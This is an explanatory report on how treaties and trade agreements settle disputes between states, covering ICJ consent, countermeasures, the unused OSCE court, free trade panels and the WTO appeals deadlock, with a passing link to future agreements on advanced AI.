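# Dispute settlement in international agreements: binding referees, unilateral action and the lessons for AI

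## How treaties deal with disputes between their members

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its members may later disagree about what it requires, or one may accuse another of breaking it, and no world court has automatic authority to decide who is right. The procedures that states use instead are called "dispute settlement". Under some treaties, members agree in advance to obey the decisions of a binding referee, which may be a tribunal, court or council. The alternative is unilateral action, in which a state decides for itself that another has broken the rules and responds with a measure such as a tariff, withdrawal from the treaty or, at the extreme, force. Any agreement to restrain the development of advanced AI would also need a way to deal with such disputes.

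A 1995 dispute over fishing involved both unilateral action and an international court. On 9 March Canadian officers seized the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler, on the high seas off Newfoundland, beyond the 200-mile zone in which a coastal state controls fishing. Canada said it was protecting depleted stocks. Spain replied that no country may arrest another's ship there, sent a naval patrol vessel to protect its fleet, and on 28 March sued Canada before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. Both countries had accepted the Court's authority in advance, within limits they chose themselves. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) recounts that in 1994 Canada had excluded fishery conservation measures in this part of the ocean. In 1998 the Court held that the exclusion stood, even if Canada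 had made it because it doubted that its policy was legal, so the Court never ruled on the seizure. The dispute had already ended in April 1995, when the European Union and Canada negotiated a fisheries deal and Canada dropped its case against the ship.

### From negotiation to a standing court

Dispute procedures differ mainly in how much control the parties give up, and in a negotiation they give up almost none. For example, an article of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade obliges each member only to consider another's complaint sympathetically and to consult about it. Many treaties with a stronger procedure still require talks first, and a case can fail without them. Georgia sued Russia in 2008 under the UN convention against racial discrimination, but the ICJ dismissed the case in 2011 because Georgia had made no "genuine attempt" to negotiate about racial discrimination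 in particular. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties*, call the negotiation requirement a low bar, but they rely on a 2008 interim order in the same case, and the 2011 judgment is hard to reconcile with that view.

In fact-finding, an outsider establishes what happened and the parties decide what to do about it. In October 1904, a Russian fleet sailing to fight Japan mistook British trawlers in the North Sea for torpedo boats and fired on them. A commission of five admirals reported that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

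In conciliation, the outsider also proposes a settlement, which the parties may refuse. Under the 2003 agreement on the Asian Highway Network, either side can insist on conciliation. If they cannot agree on a conciliator within three months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. The conciliator's recommendation only obliges the parties to reconsider the dispute.

A compliance body is a permanent institution, set up by a treaty, that reviews whether members keep their obligations. Members report to it regularly, so it can take up a problem before anyone files a complaint. Vermeer and Akande find one in almost every environmental treaty. Lawsuits between two states are poorly suited to pollution because it often harms many countries a little, and money rarely undoes the damage.

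Some treaties allow the body that finds non-compliance to refer the finding to a more powerful body, usually the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply, and it can authorise force. Fifteen governments, rather than judges, decide by vote, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. A state therefore gives up a great deal of control by accepting referral, unless it has a veto or a reliable ally with one.

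Arbitration ends in a binding decision by judges chosen for that one dispute, usually in part by the parties. A standing court such as the ICJ already has its own judges and rules of procedure, so the parties have the least influence over who decides and how.

Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang call a procedure compulsory if one party can start it without the other's agreement at the time. Such a procedure need not be binding. One party can start the Asian Highway conciliation alone, for example, but neither has to accept the result. By contrast, the 1985 convention against apartheid in sports provides that disputes "shall" go to the ICJ, whose judgments are binding, but both sides must consent after the dispute has arisen, so either can refuse.

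### Why no state can be judged without its consent

Unlike a citizen summoned to a domestic court, a state can decline to appear before an international court unless it has agreed to that court's jurisdiction, because international law leaves states free to choose how they settle their disputes. The ICJ's predecessor applied this rule in 1923, when it refused to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia that Russia had not agreed to submit.

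Two states can consent after a dispute arises by signing a special agreement that defines the question and names the tribunal, but by then one of them usually expects to lose. They can avoid this problem by consenting in advance, most often through a compromissory clause, a treaty clause that sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. Under Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, any party to a dispute about the convention may take it to the ICJ. A state accepts such a clause by joining the treaty, unless it makes a valid reservation, a statement excluding the clause for itself. Some states have also accepted ICJ jurisdiction more broadly, through regional treaties covering legal disputes in general or through declarations like those of Spain and Canada.

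Most of the Court's contested cases rest on consent that states gave in advance. Vermeer and Akande count 150 contested cases up to December 2019. States brought 111 of them unilaterally on the basis of earlier consent, and invoked at least one compromissory clause in 59 of those. States submitted only 18 cases jointly.

A treaty's dispute clause covers only disputes about that treaty, so Georgia, during its war with Russia, had to present its grievance as racial discrimination. Clauses have also grown weaker. The usual modern clause requires negotiation, then a request for arbitration, and allows a case at the International Court of Justice only if the parties cannot organise the arbitration within six months. A state can normally opt out of the clause when it joins the treaty. On average, about 20% of members do so, and the United States and China almost always do. Where members must instead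 opt in, about 5% do.

A state that has promised to arbitrate may try to avoid doing so by claiming that the dispute falls outside its promise. In the early 1950s the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, drafted a convention under which the ICJ would have ruled on such claims. Governments criticised the draft, and by 1958 the Commission had reduced it to model rules that states could adopt or ignore, according to the Commission's *Settlement of disputes clauses* (2010).

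States can also withdraw their consent, but sometimes too late to avoid a new case. Colombia left the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty that gives the ICJ general jurisdiction, after losing a maritime case to Nicaragua in 2012. The Pact requires a year's notice, and Nicaragua filed a new case within that year. The Court ruled that it had jurisdiction.

### Binding and enforceable are different things

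A binding ruling creates a legal duty to comply, but international courts have no police to enforce it. Enforcement depends on somebody able and willing to penalise a state that refuses. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to obey International Court of Justice judgments against it. If a state does not comply, the winning state may go to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks this necessary. Nicaragua tried that after the Court ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against it by supporting the Contra rebels and mining its harbours, but the United States vetoed the resolution calling for compliance. Article 94 does not cover arbitral awards, so a state that wins an arbitration has even fewer means of enforcement unless the treaty provides some.

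A ruling can still hurt the loser. Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, treats the loss of reputation as the main penalty. A neutral finding shows other governments which side broke the agreement, which they often cannot tell otherwise, and this makes it harder for the offender to obtain agreements later. A finding of breach may also give the winner a stronger legal basis for retaliation.

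### What an injured state may do alone

A state may always take unilateral steps that are unfriendly but break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats, ending voluntary aid or refusing further talks. Lawyers call this retorsion. It requires no prior breach by the other side and no permission.

A countermeasure is an act, short of force, that would otherwise be unlawful but that international law allows a state to take in response to another state's breach. If one country violates an aviation treaty by closing its airports to another's airlines, the second may be entitled to suspend landing rights it owes the first. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind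 states generally.

Under Article 49, a countermeasure may target only the state responsible for the breach, and its purpose must be to bring that state back into compliance, not to punish it. The measure should be reversible as far as possible. Article 50 rules out the threat or use of force, violations of fundamental human rights and interference with the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. The measure must be proportionate to the injury (Article 51). Before acting, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights (Article 52). It must end the countermeasure once the other state has complied (Article 53). Article 54 leaves open how far states that are not injured may take countermeasures, for example when a government abuses its own citizens.

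These rules also require an injured state to keep following any dispute procedure that applies between the two countries. If the breach has ceased and the case is before a tribunal with power to bind them, the injured state may not start countermeasures and must suspend any under way, unless the other state is obstructing the procedure. Where no tribunal has jurisdiction, nobody reviews the injured state's judgement before it acts. The Commission discussed adding a dispute settlement clause to the 2001 articles but left it out.

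Members can respond to a material breach by suspending the treaty itself. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty has two parties and one commits such a breach, the other may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the other members may do so by unanimous agreement, and a member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any member other than the offender may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because one member's violation can endanger all the others. The Convention normally requires written notice and a three-month wait. If another party objects and the dispute is still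 unresolved a year later, either side can call for conciliation.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia misapplied the rules on treaty termination and countermeasures in a dispute over dams on the Danube. They had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. That October, Czechoslovakia began operating a substitute scheme on its own territory, which diverted most of the river. Slovakia inherited the project, and it and Hungary later took the dispute to the ICJ by special agreement. In 1997 the Court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the works and that the diversion was too disproportionate to be a lawful countermeasure. It also held that Hungary's termination was invalid, because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty in May 1992.

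A state can withdraw from a treaty even if no member has breached it. It may leave if the treaty allows withdrawal, if all the other parties agree, or if a right to leave is implied. Treaties that allow withdrawal usually set a notice period. The state remains responsible for what it did while it was a member.

The legal basis for using force is much narrower. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Breaking a treaty, even an arms control treaty, is not in itself an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but others disagree, and far fewer accept a right to strike before a threat is imminent.

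### How common dispute clauses are

Published figures for the share of treaties with a dispute settlement provision range from under a quarter to three quarters. The oldest is from 1976, when the American lawyer Louis Sohn reported that fewer than 4,000 of some 17,000 registered treaties had any clause on peaceful settlement. Guzman cites this figure and also made a small survey of his own. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, drew a random sample from four subject areas and found a provision in about half of the agreements. The book chapter *Dispute resolution provisions* (2016) repeats this result.

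| Count | Treaties examined | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn | About 17,000 registered with the League of Nations or the UN | Any settlement clause, including a bare duty to negotiate | Under 24% |
| Guzman | 100 in the UN Treaty Series, to May 1998 | Mandatory third-party settlement, excluding conciliation | 20% |
| Koremenos | Sample from economics, environment, human rights and security | Any dispute provision | About 50% |
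| Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang | 236 multilateral treaties held by the UN Secretary-General | Any procedure for disputes about the treaty | 75% (178) |
| Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang | The same 236 | A third party that one side can call in alone | 59% (140) |
| Vermeer and Akande | 239 from the same depositary | A route to the ICJ for one side alone, including opt-in clauses | 37% (89) |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from which treaties each survey covered. Sohn counted the whole register. Koremenos's sample, described in *The Continent of International Law* (2009), leaves out agreements that merely implement others, those too vague to test for compliance, and those between one state and an international organisation. It also includes investment treaties, which probably raises her share, because they supplied 12 of the 20 clauses in Guzman's survey. The treaties deposited with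 the UN Secretary-General are mostly large multilateral ones of worldwide interest, and drafters are likely to spend more effort on these.

The remaining differences between the counts come from definitions. Of Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang's 140 compulsory procedures, 43% have arbitration as the main forum, 24% the ICJ and 16% conciliation, with treaty bodies and other forums making up the remainder. So in roughly 94 of the 236 treaties, or four in ten, one side alone can take a dispute to the main forum and get a binding decision. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang count only about 34 treaties under the ICJ, compared with 89 in the Oxford report by Vermeer and Akande, because they classify each treaty by its main forum and keep opt-in clauses separate. The ICJ's website lists 294 treaties, mostly older ones, but Vermeer and Akande show that the list omits the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and includes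 the Antarctic Treaty, under which every party to a dispute must agree before the Court can hear it.

Dispute provisions tend to vary with a treaty's subject. Treaties on narcotics and refugees regularly give the ICJ jurisdiction. None of the disarmament treaties in the Oxford sample provides for compulsory jurisdiction by the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal, even as an option for members. Many rely on reporting and inspections instead.

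## Courts and panels that states created and did not use

Some dispute procedures have never received a case, even though governments negotiated them carefully and pay to maintain them. The clearest example is the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states that includes the United States, Canada, Russia and almost all of Europe. The dispute panels in free trade agreements are a milder example, because governments occasionally use them.

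### The OSCE's court

In November 1990, the leaders of Europe and North America promised to develop new ways of settling disputes, including some that would require a third party. Their foreign ministries' legal advisers drafted a treaty creating the OSCE Court. Ministers adopted it in Stockholm on 15 December 1992, and the Court opened in Geneva in 1995. Vanda Lamm, a former member of the Court's governing Bureau, recalls in its publication *The Stockholm Convention in a Europe in Crisis* (2024) that the founders expected the successor states of Yugoslavia, which was then breaking up, to bring their disputes there.

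The Court keeps lists of conciliators and arbitrators, and forms a new commission or tribunal for each dispute. Any party to the Stockholm Convention can start conciliation against any other party without that state's agreement at the time. Article 18 requires only that the two states have failed to settle the dispute by negotiation within a reasonable period. The complaining state files an application with the Court's registrar. Each side then picks a conciliator from the list, and the Court's Bureau picks the rest.

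The commission hears both sides in confidence and tries to help them settle. If that fails, it writes a final report with its own proposals, and Article 25 gives the parties 30 days to decide whether to accept them. If either party refuses, the proposals bind neither, and the report goes to the OSCE's council of ministers. The OSCE decides by consensus, so the state that rejected the proposals can also block any collective response.

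A state can join the Convention without consenting to binding arbitration. Under Article 26, two states can agree to arbitrate a particular dispute. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts arbitration with any other state that has made the same declaration, and it may exclude disputes about territory or national defence. Even between two states that have made such declarations, the complainant must first go through conciliation and then wait until 30 days after the conciliation report reaches the council.

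States outside the Convention can use both conciliation and arbitration if the other side agrees, according to the OSCE's *Court of Conciliation and Arbitration* page. The Court is cheap for its members because they jointly pay the arbitrators. Vasilka Sancin, a member of the Bureau, estimates that a state would save €500,000 to €1 million in a case before five arbitrators, compared with arbitration elsewhere.

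When the OSCE Court published its account in March 2024, 34 states had joined the Convention and none had ever submitted a dispute. The more recent OSCE page mentions no case but gives no count, so the court's complete disuse is established only up to March 2024.

### Why no state has gone there

Members of the Court offer several explanations for why it has not been used, and the easiest to check is that important states never joined. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey are all outside the Convention. Ukraine belongs to it but could not take Russia to conciliation, and Armenia could not take Azerbaijan. This explains why the Court played no part in Europe's worst conflicts, though a report that Russia was free to reject would probably have achieved little anyway. It does not explain why the member states have not used the Court with each other, since any of the 34 could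 have started conciliation against any other.

Competition from other courts explains more of the disuse of the OSCE's court. Germany sued Italy at the ICJ in 2008 and again in 2022 over claims in Italian courts arising from Nazi-era crimes. Both countries belong to the Stockholm Convention, but they had also accepted a 1957 European treaty that allows either to sue the other at the ICJ. The ICJ could give Germany a binding judgment, whereas the OSCE's court could offer only a non-binding proposal unless Italy agreed to a binding ruling. Governments also take each other to the European Court of Human Rights. Stelios Perrakis, a former member of the OSCE's court, put the number of such cases at 47.

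Competition from other courts explains less well why Slovenia and Croatia did not use the Court for their border dispute. Both were Yugoslav successor states, which the founders had hoped would use it. The two governments spent almost two decades trying different procedures and, according to Sancin, considered both conciliation and arbitration at the Court. In 2009 they agreed instead to set up a separate tribunal, which they had to pay for themselves. No other court had automatic authority over the border, so they needed a new agreement whichever forum they chose.

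Croatia probably agreed to arbitration with Slovenia because it wanted to join the European Union. Slovenia was holding up Croatia's membership negotiations, and the arbitration agreement unblocked them. The OSCE's court could offer no comparable incentive. Even so, Croatia rejected the tribunal's award in 2017, and the two states have still not fully carried it out.

Some of the Court's members blame its low profile for its lack of use. Lamm doubts that political decision-makers know about it, and Sancin notes that it had no official logo until 2022. Greater publicity might help with some disputes, but it would not have helped with the Slovenian border, because both governments had already considered using the Court.

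Emmanuel Decaux, the Court's president, attributes its disuse mainly to a lack of political will. This explanation is nearly circular, since it restates that governments did not want to use the Court. The same governments have gone to the ICJ, the human rights court and arbitration, so a general unwillingness to face third parties cannot be the reason. Their reluctance must concern this Court in particular, or the disputes that no other court could hear.

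Another obstacle is that no state has yet filed a case. Lamm expects the Court to be faster than the ICJ, but warns that having each commission write its own rules of procedure could cause delay. The first state to file would take the risk of not knowing how long its case would last.

### Dispute panels in free trade agreements

A free trade agreement lowers tariffs and other barriers between two or more countries. Most countries with such agreements also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has its own dispute system, so a government may be able to choose where to bring a complaint against a partner. Vidigal (2017), in *Why Is There So Little Litigation under Free Trade Agreements?*, compared the use of the two systems from 2007 to 2016. WTO members opened 169 disputes, and the organisation adopted 64 original rulings. Nearly 300 free trade agreements were in force when he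 wrote, yet he found only one trade case between states that began and finished under them in that period, a complaint by Costa Rica about El Salvador's tariffs. A labour case that the United States began against Guatemala in 2010 did not end until 2017.

Disputes that governments never file leave few records, so Vidigal listed the WTO complaints that free trade partners had filed against each other since 2007. He asked why each had not gone to a panel under the partners' own agreement. The table below sorts the 33 complaints, counted by WTO case number, according to the reasons he gives.

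| Situation under the trade agreement | Complaints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The complainant could not start a panel alone, or the subject was excluded | 12 | Four complaints between Russia and Ukraine |
| The respondent could, or might, block the panel | 8 | Six complaints among the United States, Canada and Mexico |
| A procedure existed but was untested | 8 | Indonesia's complaint about Australia's plain tobacco packaging |
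| A working procedure was available | 5 | Norway's complaint about the EU's restrictions on seal products |

Vidigal argues that even a working panel under a trade agreement would be less useful to the complainant than a WTO ruling. About 90% of WTO rulings find a violation, so complainants are usually sure of their case and mainly want an impartial body to confirm it publicly. All WTO members formally adopt the ruling, and any of them may press the loser to comply. After six months, compliance becomes a standing item at their meetings. The loser's reputation therefore suffers among all the governments it may want to trade with. Under a bilateral agreement, only the complainant can press the loser, so a government may decide it is better off retaliating without a ruling.

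The mechanism is plausible, but the list provides little direct evidence for it. In 28 of the 33 complaints, the weakness of the trade agreement's own procedure is enough to explain the choice of the WTO. Central American countries brought four of the other five against the Dominican Republic, and the WTO ruled on them before anyone had completed a case under their shared agreement. The last is Norway's complaint about an EU measure that Canada also challenged, and Canada could not have joined Norway before the EU's court.

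Beyer (2021), in *Dispute Settlement in Preferential Trade Agreements and the WTO*, doubts that governments had much choice of forum. He counted 620 pairings of a complainant with a respondent in all WTO disputes up to December 2019. In 143 of them the two sides already shared a trade agreement, and in 104 that agreement provided for a panel or court. The agreement clearly covered the subject of the complaint in only 38 of those cases, or 46 on a generous reading. Just six of those 46 involved a coalition of complainants that could not have formed under the trade agreement. This low number counts against one part of Vidigal's argument, though Beyer did not measure the pressure that other WTO members exert after a ruling.

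Beyer also found 46 cases that governments had started under 15 trade agreements. That is many more than one would expect from Vidigal's figures, partly because Beyer covered all years and included cases that never reached a ruling. At least 21 of these cases could apparently have gone to the WTO instead. He concludes that the trade agreements' panels are not unusually idle. Fewer than 1% of all pairs of WTO members have ever had a WTO panel ruling between them, and trade agreements would match that rate if nine pairs of partners had obtained a ruling.

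Beyer's benchmark implies far too few cases under trade agreements, because countries tend to sign these agreements with the partners they trade with most, and those are also the partners they quarrel with. By his own figures, about 8% of country pairs with a trade agreement (87 of roughly 1,040) have had a WTO dispute at some point, compared with about 1% of pairs without an agreement. His finding that most of these complaints could not have been brought anywhere else is much stronger.

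### How a respondent could block a NAFTA panel

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 to 2020, let one government request a panel without the other's consent. The respondent could still stop a case by refusing to cooperate in choosing the panellists. Panellists normally came from a standing list that all three governments had to approve. If a disputing government failed to make its choices, names were to be drawn from the list by lot. Without an agreed list there were no names to draw, and either side could reject nominees from outside it.

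The United States blocked the appointment of panellists after Mexico requested a NAFTA panel in 2000 over access for its sugar exports. NAFTA panels issued three reports, the last in February 2001. The three countries kept bringing complaints against one another at the WTO, where the Director-General appoints the panellists if the parties cannot agree.

Other trade agreements may have the same weakness. *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions* (Claussen, Elsig and Polanco, 2025) reports that only 17% of trade agreements outside the WTO let an outsider appoint panellists when the parties fail to agree. Another 18% choose the chair by lot from a list, which works only if the list exists.

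### More cases since 2020

Claussen and colleagues count fewer than twenty final rulings between states under trade agreements before 2020, and more than a dozen new cases since. They think one likely cause is that governments wanted a substitute for the WTO, whose appeals body stopped working in December 2019. But most of the new cases concern obligations that do not exist under WTO rules. For example, the EU brought a case against South Korea under the sustainable development chapter of their agreement. The United States also had a political reason to bring cases, because it had withdrawn its support for the WTO's system and wanted to show that its own trade agreements could be enforced.

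### Does silence mean failure?

An unused procedure can still affect what governments do. A government may avoid a breach because it expects to lose a case, or settle privately once its partner threatens to file one. It is similarly uncertain whether the short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no member has ever requested, influence governments. For trade, the best evidence that disuse can be benign comes from Mavroidis and Sapir, whose work Vidigal cites. They found that after a country signs a trade agreement with the EU or the United States, the two sides bring fewer WTO cases against each other, and no wave of cases under the new agreement takes their place.

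*Friendship and Trade Agreements*, a 2025 draft paper by Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal, offers an explanation for this pattern. Trade officials from partner countries meet regularly in joint committees, get to know one another and deal with most problems informally. A formal complaint would damage those relations and might provoke one in return. A Chilean negotiator told the researchers that "we don't even call them disputes, we call them disagreements".

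These readings lead to different expectations. If the procedure deters breaches, breaches should be rare. If it encourages settlement, disputes should arise and then end, and governments should occasionally file a case and drop it when the other side gives way. Disputes that last for years or end up in other courts suggest that the procedure has failed. So does a rule that lets the respondent block the case, because a threat to file then puts little pressure on the respondent. The most informative evidence comes from changes in who may file or how easily. If complaints multiply after such a change, disputes existed before it but went unfiled.

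The evidence suggests that the OSCE's court has failed. Its members had disputes with each other, including one that lasted almost two decades, but they took them elsewhere. There is also no sign that the prospect of going to the court led governments to settle. About 40% of WTO disputes lead to a panel ruling and many others end in a settlement or withdrawal, whereas nobody has even filed an application at the OSCE's court. Some government may have used the threat of conciliation in private talks, but Decaux, who had every reason to claim such successes, does not defend the court's lack of cases in this way. He compares it to a fire engine that stays in the garage, which would be fine if there were no fires, and then points to the number of disputes that governments have left unresolved.

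The record is more mixed for trade agreements. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, publishes the status of complaints its members raise in consultations, and Stiller and colleagues examined 496 of them from 1996 to 2023. Members recorded 47% as concluded and 17% as concluded unsatisfactorily. Another 25% were still pending, most of them after more than 20 years, and 11% had received no response. Only 12 disputes in Mercosur's history led to an arbitration award. Private settlement may explain much of the 47%, and some of the pending complaints may have lost their importance or ended in talks elsewhere. But in many cases the complaining government seems to have put up with the problem. Stiller and colleagues see this as restraint between friends, which may be good for relations but also lets some breaches continue without a remedy.

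A complaint can be recorded as "concluded" without being resolved. In June 2014 Brazil complained about Argentine restrictions on its beef, which Argentina linked to the risk of mad cow disease. Argentina did not finish reclassifying that risk until 2017, when it offered to open its market once inspectors had certified the producers. Brazil did not reply to the proposed dates for the inspectors' visits, and officials closed the file five months later.

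In the Andean Community, another South American bloc, reforms in the late 1990s allowed companies and individuals to complain directly about breaches by member states. Since then they have started about two and a half times as many infringement procedures as governments have. Some of those complaints were presumably weak, but the difference suggests that a lack of breaches is not the only reason governments file few cases.

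North America provides a similar test. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 lets a complainant complete the panel when the respondent refuses to take part, and all three governments have since been involved in panel cases. These cases cannot be attributed to the panel rule alone, because the new agreement also contains stricter rules, which give governments more to dispute, and it took effect just after the WTO's appeals body stopped working. But deterrence is a poor explanation for the long period without panel cases under NAFTA, because Mexico tried to bring a case and the United States blocked it.

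## The World Trade Organization: binding rulings, blocked appeals and tariffs

Until 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect. Panels of experts heard complaints under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), but each step required a consensus of the members, including the accused government. That government could block the creation of a panel or the adoption of its report, and unadopted reports had no legal force.

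The WTO took over GATT's rules in 1995 and reversed this default. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), the members set up a panel, adopt its report and authorise retaliation unless they all agree not to. The winning member would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favour, so in practice these decisions are automatic.

A dispute over bananas went through both the GATT and the WTO. In 1993 five Latin American countries complained that European import rules favoured bananas from former European colonies. Two GATT panels agreed with them, but the European Community blocked both reports. Guatemala, one of the five, tried again at the WTO with the United States and three other countries. They won in 1997, and this time the Europeans could not block the ruling. The Europeans still did not fully comply, and in 1999 the WTO authorised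 the United States to retaliate against $191 million of European trade a year. The governments did not negotiate a final settlement until December 2009.

### The bargain over Section 301

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government investigate another country's trade practices and respond with tariffs. In October 1988, the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian paper, medicines and electronics because Brazil did not grant patents on drugs. American officials argued that they had to act alone because the country complained about could block a GATT case. Other governments wanted the United States to stop judging its own complaints.

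The negotiations that created the WTO dealt with both complaints. The United States got rulings that the loser could not block, and the other governments got Article 23, which requires a member seeking redress for a breach to use the WTO's procedure. The member may not decide for itself that a breach has occurred, and it needs authorisation before it retaliates. This is stricter than the general law on countermeasures. A member that retaliates without authorisation breaks the rules even if its accusation is correct.

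The United States kept Section 301, and the European Community challenged the law in 1998 because it required American officials to decide within 18 months whether another country had broken a trade agreement, even if the WTO had not yet ruled. In December 1999 a panel found that such a deadline would normally breach Article 23. It cleared the law because the US government had promised to wait for the WTO's findings, but warned that the law would no longer be acceptable if a later government abandoned that promise.

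Article 23 also leaves a gap. Section 301 covers practices that the United States considers unreasonable even if they break no agreement, and a government that penalises such a practice can argue that it is not ruling on a WTO breach. Its tariffs may still be unlawful, because WTO members have promised to keep tariffs within agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, to treat one another equally.

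### From complaint to retaliation

The Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all WTO members, supervises each case. The table gives the main time limits and shows how little the respondent can do to stop a case when the appeals system is functioning.

| Stage | Time limit | What the respondent can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases such as perishable goods | Nothing. If it does not reply within 10 days, the complainant can request a panel at once |
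| Creating a panel | The second meeting that considers the request | The first request only |
| Choosing panellists | 20 days, then 10 more for the Director-General to appoint them | Nothing, though it can object to names for compelling reasons |
| Panel report | Normally 6 months, and at most 9 from the panel's creation | Nothing |
| Adoption | 60 days after the report goes to members | Adoption, by appealing |
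| Appeal | Normally 60 days, and at most 90 | Nothing |
| Time to comply | Normally no more than 15 months; an arbitrator decides if the parties disagree | Nothing |
| Retaliation | 30 days after the time to comply ends, or 60 if an arbitrator reviews the amount | Nothing, though it can dispute the amount |

A complainant may wait about two and a half years for permission to retaliate even if every stage keeps to its time limit, and cases usually take longer. Many of the limits had fallen out of use by 2019, according to the Cato Institute (2019), an American think tank. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and received permission to retaliate in 2019.

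The complainant normally receives no compensation for the harm it suffers before the other side complies. Retaliation must be equivalent to the continuing harm and must stop once the other side complies. A government can therefore impose an unlawful tariff, lose the case, withdraw the tariff just before retaliation begins and face no penalty.

Retaliation is less effective for small economies because their tariffs hardly hurt a large one. Ecuador won the right to retaliate over bananas, including by suspending European intellectual property rights, but never used it.

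### How often governments comply

Brazil's complaint against the United States in July 2026 was the 646th WTO complaint since 1995. The United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114, more than any other members, according to the head of the WTO's legal division in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Estimates of how often losing governments comply with WTO rulings usually fall between 80% and 90%, depending on how researchers count late and partial compliance. Robert Hudec, a legal scholar who studied GATT disputes from 1948 to 1989, found that the losing side eventually accepted about 90% of adverse reports, even though it could have blocked them. The two figures are hard to compare because the WTO's switch to adopting reports by default also changed which cases governments brought. Under GATT, governments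 had little reason to pursue a case that the other side was determined to block.

Some losing governments never comply. In November 2026 the United States was still submitting progress reports on a 2001 ruling about its duties on Japanese steel (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Vidigal argues that keeping a dispute on the WTO's agenda puts pressure on the loser, but this one is still unsettled after 25 years.

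### How the United States stopped appeals

The WTO's founders added an Appellate Body to give governments some protection against bad panel reports, which they could no longer block. It had seven members serving four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case. The founders kept the default rule that appointments require consensus, so any WTO member can block one.

In May 2016 the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, because it objected to rulings he had joined. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members expired, which left the Appellate Body unable to hear new appeals.

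The United States objected to both the Appellate Body's procedure and its interpretation of trade rules. Under the 1994 rules, "in no case shall the proceedings exceed 90 days", but the Appellate Body often took longer without asking the parties. It may review only legal questions, but the United States accused it of re-examining facts. The Appellate Body also expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, although the rules do not make those rulings binding precedents.

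The most important complaint was that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted. One example involved "zeroing", a method the United States used to calculate duties on goods that foreign companies sold in America for less than at home. When officials averaged the price differences, they counted the difference as zero for any sale where the American price was higher, which increased the average and raised the duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, but the United States maintained that no WTO agreement prohibited it. In October 2026, the United States listed 56 examples of what it considered overreach between 2000 and 2019.

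Defenders of the Appellate Body blamed the delays on large and complex cases. They pointed out that the rules oblige it to address every legal issue the parties raise. They also argued that panels could not give governments the predictability they had asked for if each panel decided the same questions afresh. Members can also overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day limit and the limits on precedent and factual review. The United States rejected it, saying that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing rules.

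The United States was right about the 90 days, because the text allows no exception. Whether zeroing was lawful is much less clear, and a government that keeps losing on a question has an obvious interest in calling the answer overreach. But the complaint does reflect a weakness in the 1995 design. Members had no practical way to correct a mistaken ruling, because they adopt appeal rulings automatically and a three-quarters majority is very hard to assemble. Blocking appointments was the only strong form of pressure a single government could still apply.

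The Biden administration also blocked appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. Colombia argued that reform talks do not excuse members from their existing duty to fill them.

### Appeals into the void

The end of the Appellate Body gave losing governments a new way to block a ruling. Members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete. If the loser appeals to a body that cannot hear the case, the appeal never ends, the ruling never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

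Governments had done this 25 times by September 2026, including four times in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian. Besides the United States, they included Indonesia, which appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports.

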